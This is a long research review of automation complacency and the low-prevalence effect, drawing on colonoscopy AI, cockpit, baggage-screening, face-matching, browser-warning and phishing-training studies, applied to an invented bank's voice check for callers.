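Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports research by NASA psychologist Stephen Casner indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) studied airline pilots' manual flying, and medical researchers now cite their work as evidence that heavy automation erodes this skill. Critical thinking is the closer comparison for a call centre, because an agent is more likely to forget what to do with a strange answer than how to read out a security question.

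The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. Because of this, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could compare how well the same 19 doctors did without AI before and after they began using it.

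The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in roughly the three months before. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

This detection rate is the share of all patients in whom an adenoma was found. Nobody knows how many of the patients had one, so the rate doesn't show how many were missed, and the comparison depends on the two groups of patients being alike. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group.

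Other differences are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The doctors were busier, and the extra patients may have differed in ways that the records don't show. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation is also a possible explanation for the drop in detection. Detection fell most at the centres whose doctors had found the most adenomas at the start, which would happen if their starting figures had been partly luck.

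In examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the software was making up for part of a decline it had caused, but the same rates would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

If Budzyń and colleagues are right, comparing days with AI to days without it overstates the software's benefit, because performance on the days without it has got worse. A bank could make the same mistake by comparing agents with and without a voice check in the same month. To avoid this, it would need to have measured the agents' catch rate before installing the check.

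Even if the decline was real, a changed habit of looking seems a likelier explanation than a loss of skill. To rule out an effect of time, Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much over such a short period. The same argument counts against the idea that they forgot in three months how to recognise an adenoma. The paper cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on, and a doctor used to waiting for a marker might keep waiting when the software is off. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often as before, but there were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

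In a letter under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, which acts immediately, from a slower change they call skill reallocation. Clinicians practise less what a tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. Van de Sande and colleagues don't regard skill reallocation as harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

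Later evidence has not confirmed deskilling. One hospital put detection software in half of its examination rooms between 2021 and 2023, and its doctors showed no sign of losing skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) is a prospective trial in Norway that counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the evidence inconsistent because one observational study suggested a decline and a prospective trial found that doctors got neither better nor worse. The evidence for lapses of attention is currently much stronger than the evidence for rapid loss of skill in experienced people. These studies provide little evidence about new staff who never learned to do the check unaided.

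### From the cockpit to the contact centre

The participants in the cockpit experiments knew that monitoring was part of their job. A call-centre agent may have no such duty once the voice check is in place, and is unlikely to monitor better than they did. Assigning the duty may not help. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

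The displays differ even more than the duties. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, next to an aid that was sometimes wrong. A bank agent has no gauge that shows who is really calling. The drop from 97% to 59% therefore cannot be applied to a bank, where agents who question every caller start from a much lower catch rate, which has less room to fall. The rate would probably still fall wherever agents have some useful evidence of their own and a machine that makes it seem unnecessary.

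A busy agent might notice more than the multitasking experiments suggest, because hesitations and odd requests come up in the conversation the agent is already following. A person steering with a joystick, by contrast, has to look away from that task to check a gauge. However, a skilled impostor tries to sound normal, so the signs may be harder to spot than an abnormal gauge reading.

Staff also have to know about the check before they can rely on it. The experiments are a fair guide to how an agent will behave when the screen shows "Authenticated", and perhaps when it shows nothing but the agent has heard in training that software screens every call. They provide little evidence about agents who don't know a check is running.

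The failure rates suggest that results would be worse in practice. Skitka's aid gave no alert for 6% of events. Impostors make up a far smaller share of the calls that the invented bank's software passes, so an agent can go for days without a chance to discover that the software makes mistakes.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that laboratory data can predict performance there. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should develop principles by observing real work. That seems too pessimistic about the basic finding, which held for both students and professional pilots, but their argument is a good reason to distrust any specific number. A bank that wants to know how often its agents catch impostors who have passed a voice check will have to place test impostors among its own calls and count how many get through.

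## Experiments at simulated checkpoints: rare threats and automatic verdicts

In Skitka's cockpit experiment, the aid got 12 events in 100 wrong, so students encountered a mistake about every five minutes. An airport officer at an X-ray machine, by contrast, may never see a real bomb. Psychologists study the effect of this rarity by varying how often threats appear at simulated checkpoints. In related experiments, participants see a machine's verdict on each case before giving their own answer, and some of the verdicts are wrong.

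### Rare weapons in simulated baggage

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, from 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find a target in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, the miss rate was about four times as high, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of cancer screening.

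This drop is much smaller than signal detection theory predicts for an ideal observer. An ideal observer who weighs misses and false alarms equally and catches 93% of targets at 50% prevalence would catch only about 47% at 1% prevalence.

Wolfe and Van Wert later explained the misses with two thresholds, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. One is the criterion of signal detection theory, and the other is how long a person searches before giving up and passing the bag. Eye-tracking studies support the idea that people give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that they then look at fewer objects in each picture. Some misses may happen simply because a person who has pressed the "nothing there" key two hundred times in a row presses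 it again before finishing the search.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence, usually between 2% and 5%, with one of around 50%. Rarity raised people's criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for psychology. It had no reliable effect on sensitivity, with an estimated loss of 0.13 standard deviations and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.37 to a gain of 0.11. Giving up early ought to reduce sensitivity somewhat, since people can't recognise a gun they never looked at, but the average loss is evidently small.

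The direction of the shift in criterion is much more certain than its size, and the pooled estimate is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which often means that small studies with weak results weren't published. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the about 140 comparisons that met their inclusion rules.

This is fairly good news for the invented bank. The forecast that its agents would catch 30% of impostors among passed calls, down from 60%, assumed that rarity moves only the criterion, and the experiments mostly support that assumption. Agents whose criterion has moved can still tell an impostor from a customer, but they need a reason to act on a weaker suspicion.

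Training does not remove the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained US airport screeners on five sets of simulated bags. In the first three sets and the last, at most 5% of the bags held a gun, knife or bomb. In the fourth set half of them did, and the screeners also learned after each bag whether they had been right. They caught a larger share of threats in the fourth set and were still doing better in the fifth, when threats were rare again. Every screener worked through the sets in the same order, so practice may explain part of the later gain. In the pooled results, too, professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices.

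*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a much more alarming figure, a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners. It comes from covert tests of US airport checkpoints that the press reported in 2015. The testers tried to get past the whole checkpoint, including the search of their bodies, so the figure is little help in judging how rarity affects detection or how well screeners search X-ray images in particular.

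### Why feedback can make people miss more

In many laboratory tasks, participants find out after every answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback increased the criterion shift by about one standard deviation. When threats are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that a harmless case was harmless, and people learn to expect only harmless cases. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the shift at real checkpoints, where most answers get no feedback.

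Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues had people sort single items into categories, and as one category became rarer, people began to include milder cases in it. A fraud team that sees little fraud might similarly start to treat slightly odd payments as suspicious. In visual search, though, withholding feedback has generally reduced the low-prevalence effect without reversing it.

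Feedback about misses works differently from feedback in general. When Schwark and colleagues falsely told participants that they had missed some targets, the participants became more willing to report a target and found more of the rare ones. In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues reversed the usual bias by giving people summaries that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed. Both results fit the attentional account of complacency, in which noticing a failure makes people look harder. Telling a bank's agents about frauds that got through would probably make them more vigilant, while showing them a green tick after every ordinary call could make them less so.

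Feedback at real checkpoints is also lopsided. Like call-centre agents, officers soon learn the consequences of a false alarm but seldom hear about a miss. This probably raises their criterion for reporting a threat, even though nobody scores their answers.

### Rare impostors and rare phishing emails

Checking an identity card is simpler than searching a bag because it requires only one comparison, but it is still surprisingly hard with strangers' faces. Papesh and Goldinger varied how often two photographs showed different people. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that participants missed 25% of mismatches when these made up half the pairs, and nearly half of them when they made up 10%. Participants also shifted their criterion towards answering "same person".

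Later results are mixed. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, cite two experiments in which rarity made no significant difference to accuracy. They point out that Papesh and Goldinger gave participants feedback and the other researchers did not. Papesh and colleagues have since found that rarity affected accuracy in face matching only when they gave feedback, which supports the idea that feedback explains the different results.

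However, *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed to detect rare fake IDs. *You shall not pass*, another study of fake IDs, found that participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rare, including genuine matches when those made up only 20% of the total. This would not happen if impostors were simply harder to judge. The study puts the real share of travellers with a fake ID below 1%, far lower than in its experiments, and predicts higher real error rates for that reason. This is plausible, but real officers also get much less feedback, which would tend to lower error rates.

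*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, a review, describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock gave three groups a mailbox where 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails were malicious. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed in the 1% group. Each participant handled 300 emails, so people in that group saw only three attacks, and each attack accounted for a third of their score. The comparison between groups is therefore more reliable than any individual's catch rate. The higher success rate alone also does not show whether participants had become less able to recognise an attack or just less willing to report one.

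Sawyer and Hancock called their result the "prevalence paradox". A filter that removes most attacks makes the reader more likely to miss those that remain.

Their two extreme groups can represent one mailbox before and after filtering. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emails are attacks. A filter that stops 192 of them and no genuine mail leaves eight attacks among 808 emails, or about 1%. A better filter that stops 199 leaves one attack among 801 emails, and the person reading them has even less reason to expect it.

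However, the paradox applies to the reader's catch rate and seldom to the total damage. Even if the reader falls for all eight remaining attacks, fewer succeed than without the filter, unless the reader used to catch more than 96% unaided.

### A verdict on two faces

People catch a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, even when no machine is helping them. Many checkpoints now also give staff an automatic verdict. At an airport e-gate, software compares a live picture of the traveller with the photograph stored in the passport, while an officer watches a screen and is supposed to overrule the software's mistakes. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people can overrule such mistakes. They note that in its guidance Frontex, the European border agency, expects one operator to supervise up to seven gates.

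In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed two different people. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved. The students knew that some labels would be wrong.

Fysh and Bindemann told the first group to ignore the labels, but the labels still influenced them. These students recognised 69% of impostors with a correct label and 61% of those labelled "same". The second group was told to check each pair carefully before deciding. They caught 70% of impostors with a correct label, 69% with no resolved label and 48% with a wrong label. A correct label therefore hardly helped this group catch impostors, while a wrong one lowered their detection rate by 21 percentage points.

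The third group began with two blocks that had no wrong labels, and received feedback in the first. When wrong labels appeared in the last block, accuracy on impostors was 39 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled impostor in that block, so the figure is based on 30 answers. The feedback had also taught the students that impostors were rare. Even so, this experiment comes closest to testing the effect of the months of perfect verdicts that a good machine provides.

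Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, ran a larger test on paper, with no time limit. They analysed answers from 343 adults who judged 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some read that a computer had already judged each pair, others read that a person had, and a control group saw no verdict. Each pair was labelled "same" for half the people who saw verdicts and "different" for the other half, so the labels gave no clue to the correct answer.

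| Share of different-person pairs that people did not accept as a match | No verdict | Verdict "different" (right) | Verdict "same" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | 63% | 69% | 61% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check each pair | 69% | 70% | 48% |
| Howard and colleagues | 81% | 83% | 75% |

People overruled a wrong "same" verdict between about half and three quarters of the time, so they were evidently not following the software blindly. But in every row they caught fewer impostors with the wrong verdict than with none, so the software's false acceptances also made the human check less reliable.

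Howard and colleagues found that the verdict influenced participants equally whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although participants said they distrusted other people more. As in Skitka's experiment, participants' stated trust was a poor predictor of how much they relied on the advice.

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues disagreed, because distraction should have lowered sensitivity and they found no reliable drop. Instead, the labels shifted the criterion, so people told "same" needed less resemblance before agreeing. Participants had no other tasks, so this is good evidence about people in that situation. It is weak evidence against the attentional account as a whole, because complacency in the cockpit experiments appeared when other tasks competed for attention.

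An automatic verdict influences people more when they can see less for themselves. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's decisions influenced people's judgements more when faces were masked. A bad phone line presumably also makes an automatic verdict more influential when a call-centre agent is judging a voice.

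### Does the person improve on the machine?

In these experiments, people with an aid usually do better than people without one, but on average they do worse than the aid alone. This does not support the usual argument for keeping an officer beside the software, which is that the two together will do better than either alone.

Carragher and Hancock found this in five experiments with a simulated face recognition system. In a follow-up, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), Carragher, Sturman and Hancock gave 160 people an aid that was right on 95% of face pairs and told them its accuracy. The participants' own accuracy rose from 82% to 91%, but it would have reached 95% if they had accepted every verdict.

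The reported averages suggest that people lost accuracy mostly by overturning the aid's correct verdicts. Each person judged 40 pairs with the aid, which got two of them wrong. The average person corrected 1.1 of those two errors but made about 3.5 errors in all, so roughly 2.6 of them must have been correct verdicts that the person overturned, more than twice the number of errors corrected.

Without the aid, people judged the same difficult pairs correctly 78% of the time. When the aid gave the wrong verdict, those who had said they trusted it were right 53% of the time, and the rest were right 67% of the time. Those who trusted the aid still gained more from it overall, because they overturned fewer of its correct verdicts. An organisation that tries to make its staff more sceptical of an accurate aid could easily lower their accuracy.

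Individual results varied widely around the average. Of the 160 people, 37 beat the aid, and 15 of those made no errors. They tended to be good at matching faces before they had any help. Selecting such people for the job looks more promising than urging everyone else to be careful, but the test was fairly easy, and some of the 37 may have been lucky over 40 pairs.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them an automated verdict adds friction, but it did not protect them from the machine's errors in an experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. The 129 participants looked at two faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw the aid's verdict and answered again. The faces had disappeared by the time they gave their second answer, so they could not check them again. Accuracy rose from 65% to 79%,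 still far below the aid's 92.3%. On pairs where the aid was wrong, accuracy fell by between 31% and 45% of its initial level. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched to the wrong verdict on 33% of these pairs, compared with 7% for those who had been certain.

It would be better to combine that first answer statistically with the machine's. When O'Toole and colleagues combined the separate judgements of people and algorithms this way, the result was nearly perfect. A formula can weight each judgement by its past accuracy, whereas people who combine them in their heads seem to give their own impression too much weight when the machine is right and too little when it is wrong.

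Mueller and colleagues used a real face recognition system that judged all 160 of their face pairs correctly, and told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate in the past. Only 10% of the pairs were mismatches. No participant scored 100%, although they could have done so by accepting all the system's verdicts.

Half of the design concerned what the screen displayed. One group saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold, and another saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved equally in sensitivity, but the group with bare verdicts became more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more impostors. This happened even on new pairs whose verdict they had not yet seen. People with scores changed their answers less when the score was close to the threshold, while those with bare verdicts changed them as much for doubtful cases as for clear ones. This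 supports the earlier guess that "match, low confidence" is a safer message for a bank agent than "Successful".

The benefit may not extend to the system's errors, the cases that matter most, because participants using a flawless system had no wrong verdicts to catch. Kokje and colleagues used a real system that made errors. Adding a similarity rating raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and the entire gain came from pairs the system had judged correctly.

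Kokje and colleagues also tested rarity and verdicts together, making 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs mismatches. Rarity had no significant effect on accuracy, but it biased people towards answering "match". Accuracy may not have changed because participants got no feedback. The experiment could also have missed quite a large effect, because the rarest condition had only two mismatches among its 40 pairs.

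Hua and colleagues cite similar results from experiments in which people searching luggage images with an automatic aid did worse than the aid alone. But officers are harder to replace in luggage screening than at a passport gate, because an automatic detector typically looks for one class of threat, such as explosives, and a person still has to look for others, such as knives.

All these comparisons count a missed impostor and a wrongly stopped traveller as equally bad, but a border agency would not. If letting an impostor through is 50 times worse than delaying an honest traveller, an officer who corrects one false match can overturn several correct ones and still do more good than harm. The experiments show that people lower the accuracy of a good face matcher, but not that they lower security.

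### The officer behind the e-gate

The officer at an e-gate must also check the travellers the software rejects. Fysh and Bindemann cite Frontex projections that gates would accept 0.1% of impostors and reject 5% to 10% of genuine travellers. If one of 1,000 travellers is an impostor, the gates will almost certainly stop that person, along with 50 to 100 genuine travellers. The officer must then find the one impostor among the rejected travellers, at least 98% of whom are genuine.

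At the invented bank, one flagged caller in seven was an impostor, so a flag was a strong reason for suspicion. With the e-gate's figures, a flagged traveller is still far more likely to be an impostor than an unflagged one, but impostors are rare even among those flagged. Howard and colleagues warn that officers may get into the habit of explaining rejections away and overruling them. False rejections usually have an ordinary cause, such as an old photograph, and an impostor can offer the same explanation.

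So the person checking a flagged traveller may not be vigilant. A designer can raise the share of real threats among flagged travellers by setting the software to reject fewer genuine travellers, but the same software will then accept more impostors at the gate.

### False threats in real luggage

Airports use a system called threat image projection to make threats appear more often. The X-ray machine's software occasionally inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. If the officer spots the object and presses a button, the machine displays a message that the threat was fictitious, and the officer checks the bag again without it. If the officer passes the bag, the machine displays a message that they missed a threat. Each false threat also serves as a test item for measuring the officer's catch rate.

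The feedback is useful because it tells officers about the threats they missed without also confirming each of the hundreds of harmless bags in between. The software helps less with low prevalence. If it put a false threat into one bag in 50, officers would face a prevalence of 2%, which is many times the real rate but still within the range where laboratory participants miss many threats.

Wolfe and colleagues got their improvement with a much stronger intervention. They tested seven remedies in the laboratory, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection of rare targets. The burst also raised false alarms, as a lower criterion would. At an airport, that would mean opening more bags by hand, which may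 well be worthwhile.

There is little direct public evidence on projected threats. US federal rules treat screening systems' performance data and test images as sensitive security information, so outsiders know much more about how the method works than about how many extra weapons it helps screeners find. The nearest published test, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, comes from medicine. It found that inserting known targets into a simulated screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Double screening is a demanding comparison because it doubles the work, and the result leaves open whether inserted targets are better than no remedy.

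A high score on false threats may also overstate an officer's skill. Officers could learn to recognise the test images instead of weapons, because the library is finite and an image that software has merged into a picture can look slightly wrong. Their scores would then keep rising while their catch rate for real threats stayed the same. The score is a fair measure only if the false threats are as varied and as hard to see as the real ones.

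### From students to working officers

Most participants in these studies were students or people recruited online, and many sessions lasted half an hour or less. This gives little reason to doubt the direction of the effects, because screeners and security professionals also miss rare threats, and wrong automatic verdicts have misled students, online workers and members of the public.

The effects could be smaller or larger at a real checkpoint than in these experiments. Researchers choose difficult faces so that accuracy can vary, and participants face no consequences for letting an impostor through. Mueller and colleagues think that officials who know the consequences of a miss might be less biased towards "match". On the other hand, the machine's verdict was wrong on at least 2% of pairs in nearly all these experiments, and on half of the pairs in the test by Howard and colleagues. An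 officer who sees one false match in a year has far more opportunity than these participants to stop expecting them.

Short experiments also cannot make threats as rare as they are in real life. If one comparison in 1,000 involves an impostor, a researcher needs 50,000 comparisons to observe people's answers to 50 impostors. At five or six seconds each, those comparisons take 70 to 80 hours, and if one participant did them all, the results would describe only that participant.

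Face matching is also unusually well suited to human checking, because the officer sees the same two pictures as the software and can check its verdict directly. A bank agent hears the caller but has no recording of the real customer for comparison, and so has less evidence for questioning a screen that shows "Authenticated". Participants in these experiments deferred to the software's verdict most often when they were guessing, and an agent who has never spoken to the customer before can do little more than guess.

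## Field records from browser warnings, phishing and login prompts

One argument against invisible checks is that visible ones keep people alert. Researchers can test this outside the laboratory because browser makers and employers have recorded how very large numbers of people respond to browser warnings, phishing tests and login prompts while trying to do something else.

### 25 million browser warnings

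In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Both browsers warned users about sites listed as spreading malicious software or stealing passwords, and both showed certificate warnings. Users could leave or click through to the site.

| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
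| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warning. This was better than laboratory studies had suggested. In two of those studies, between 55% and 80% of participants had clicked through a very similar Firefox certificate warning. But in one of them, more than 40% said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

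The differences between the rows roughly match how an ideal observer would behave. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while many certificate warnings came from badly configured but harmless sites. People clicked through more often where false alarms were more common.

The two browsers' click-through rates on certificate warnings differ partly because the browsers handled the warnings differently. By default, Firefox permanently remembered a user's decision to ignore a warning, and Chrome did not. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one faulty site after the warning and visits another nine times. Firefox shows this person two warnings and records a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome shows ten and records 90% for the same behavior. Chrome also did not let users override the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been most careful.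 This restriction could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

Users also showed signs of habituation. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of the certificate warnings, and users clicked through 82% of them, typically in under two seconds. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through 57% of those, taking about a second longer. Akhawe and Felt considered this consistent with warning fatigue, but also suggested that an expired certificate surprises people because it tends to appear on a site that used to work.

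Extra clicks made little difference. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed them more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and about 85% of the people who reached the last click went ahead. Perhaps people decide once and then click as many times as they have to. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) later found somewhat more benefit from extra steps, with a gain of 2% to 15% depending on how complicated the step was.

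### Safer clicks without better understanding

Felt and colleagues wanted to write a certificate warning that people would understand. They removed the technical terms, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". After Chrome adopted the design, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. But in 7,537 short survey responses, comprehension was low for every wording the researchers tried, including their own.

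The redesign therefore protected people without making them more vigilant. Someone who clicks the blue button without understanding the threat will also click it when the site is harmless, and will be no better at noticing an attack that triggers no warning.

Google next changed how long Chrome remembers a decision to ignore a certificate warning. Remembering a decision for longer spares people repeated false alarms, but it also leaves them exposed for longer if they mistook a real attack for a false alarm. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember* (2016), tested six policies in a field experiment with 1.6 million warnings. Users heeded between 56% and 70% of warnings, depending on the policy. As before, some of that difference is probably because people who would have dismissed a warning again no longer see it. Chrome had previously forgotten each decision when the browser restarted,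 and now began to keep it for a fixed period.

The web has also changed so much that the 2013 rates are out of date. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Chrome's security team therefore announced that from October 2026 the browser would by default ask permission before a first visit to any public site without HTTPS. In a trial of this setting, the median user saw less than one such warning a week. Warnings this rare should cause less habituation, but most unencrypted sites are presumably harmless, so people could still learn that the warning seldom matters.

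Habituation is real, but these counts don't show why people clicked, so they can't establish how much of the behaviour it explains. A person who dismisses a warning in a second may be acting out of habit, or may know that the site belongs to their employer and has had a faulty certificate for months. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) reports a survey that asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users for their reasons just after a real warning. They gave many reasons, which depended on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated.

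### The same warning for three weeks

Measuring habituation properly means following the same people over time. Few researchers do this, and Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes list the shortage as a gap in the field in *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (2025). *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, is an exception.

In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day and looked at computer warnings while a device tracked their eyes. Their eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their brain activity in response to the warnings also fell. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

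The second experiment measured behavior over three weeks, as 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app wanted. The researchers had forbidden four permissions, such as deleting the user's photos or charging their credit card, and had warned students that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested them. Every student had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions. One group always saw the list in the same format, while the other saw it change among 16 versions, half of them animated.

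Students who saw a fixed warning and students who saw a changing one both began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, the rejection rate had fallen to 55% with the fixed warning and 76% with the changing one.

The students still knew which permissions were dangerous but, like the pilots faced with a false fire alarm, didn't use that knowledge. In a survey afterwards, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones.

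The decline may also have occurred because students reasonably concluded that the warnings were exaggerated, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app. But both groups had the same chance to learn this, so it doesn't explain why the fixed warning did so much worse. The 21-point difference is good evidence that people had stopped looking at a familiar warning. The smaller decline with the changing warning could have either cause.

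It is less clear how long a changing design would keep working. Three weeks is much shorter than most people stay in a job, and people may get used to a design that keeps changing. The students also saw a forbidden permission in about one warning in three, far more often than bank staff would see a fraud.

### Phishing tests at two large employers

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. The page adds friction just after a person has made a mistake, when they might be most willing to learn from it.

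*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month study at a company with more than 56,000 employees. The researchers sent 14,773 of them fake phishing emails among their normal mail. Some employees saw a short warning above the fake email saying that it looked suspicious. Others saw a longer warning that listed the reasons, such as a link that did not lead where it appeared to. The researchers also compared employees who reached a training page after a dangerous action with employees who did not. The page explained the mistake and offered an optional video and quizzes.

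The warnings worked, and the longer ones were not significantly better than the short ones. The training page made employees more likely to fall for later phishing emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people false confidence in the company's IT security. If so, this is a workplace example of risk compensation, but the click records alone are not enough to confirm it.

The result for warnings also needs some caution, because the warnings appeared only on simulated attacks and were therefore always right. An email filter that is unsure about a message would also put warnings on genuine mail, and staff could learn to ignore the warnings.

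*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) notes that the trial did not test mandatory training, so its result does not cover every kind of training. A larger trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, included several other kinds. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees. The hospital system randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In the control group, those who clicked on a phishing link saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they saw training that was either general or specific to the email, as either a page to read or an interactive exercise.

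Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. How recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference. The two trials disagree about whether training pages do harm, but neither found a substantial benefit.

The most likely reason is that people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than 24%. Those who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing link, but they may have been more careful people anyway. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up to the first trial, looked at which parts of training matter. As Ho and colleagues summarise it, training helped a little, but no more than an email that only warned of consequences for failing again, so the benefit apparently came from the reminder.

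The choice of fake email affected click rates far more than the training did. Some emails drew clicks from 1% or 2% of employees and others from more than 30%. If a company sends a convincing email in January and a clumsy one in June, its failure rate will fall sharply even if nobody has become more vigilant. A bank that placed test impostors among its calls would have the same problem, so it would need tests of constant difficulty or a control group.

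It is still unknown whether the fake emails themselves keep people alert. The control group in the UC San Diego trial received them too, so the trial measured only the added effect of training. The emails might help, because each attack is more likely to succeed when attacks are rarer, an effect called the prevalence paradox. But one fake email a month hardly changes the share of attacks in a busy mailbox.

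The company trial by Lain and colleagues did find one encouraging sign of vigilance. Employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and enough of them kept using it throughout the study. Their thousands of reports revealed hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before. One alert recipient is enough to expose a mass attack. If each of 100 recipients has a 5% chance of reporting the email, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one will. The button also made reporting easier, so in this case less friction probably led to more reports. A call centre lacks this protection when an impostor speaks to a single agent.

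Phishing trials capture real behaviour at work but, like browser records, not the reasons for it. An employee who did not click may have spotted the attack or never opened the email. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 45 studies of why people fall for phishing and found that few had examined the circumstances in which people read their email.

### Asking for an answer instead of a click

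People can dismiss much of the friction in these studies without thinking. Click-through friction requires only a click or a tap, which people can make without noticing anything. Examples include the extra clicks in Firefox, a training page with a close button and a request to approve an AI agent's command. Informative friction requires a response that depends on the facts of the case, such as the name of the website the person means to visit, so someone who is not paying attention is likely to get it wrong.

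*URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly in an online experiment. Participants played an office worker handling 14 emails, three of which were phishing attacks. What happened after they clicked a link depended on their group. The results below are from the American part of the study, which had nearly 1,600 participants.

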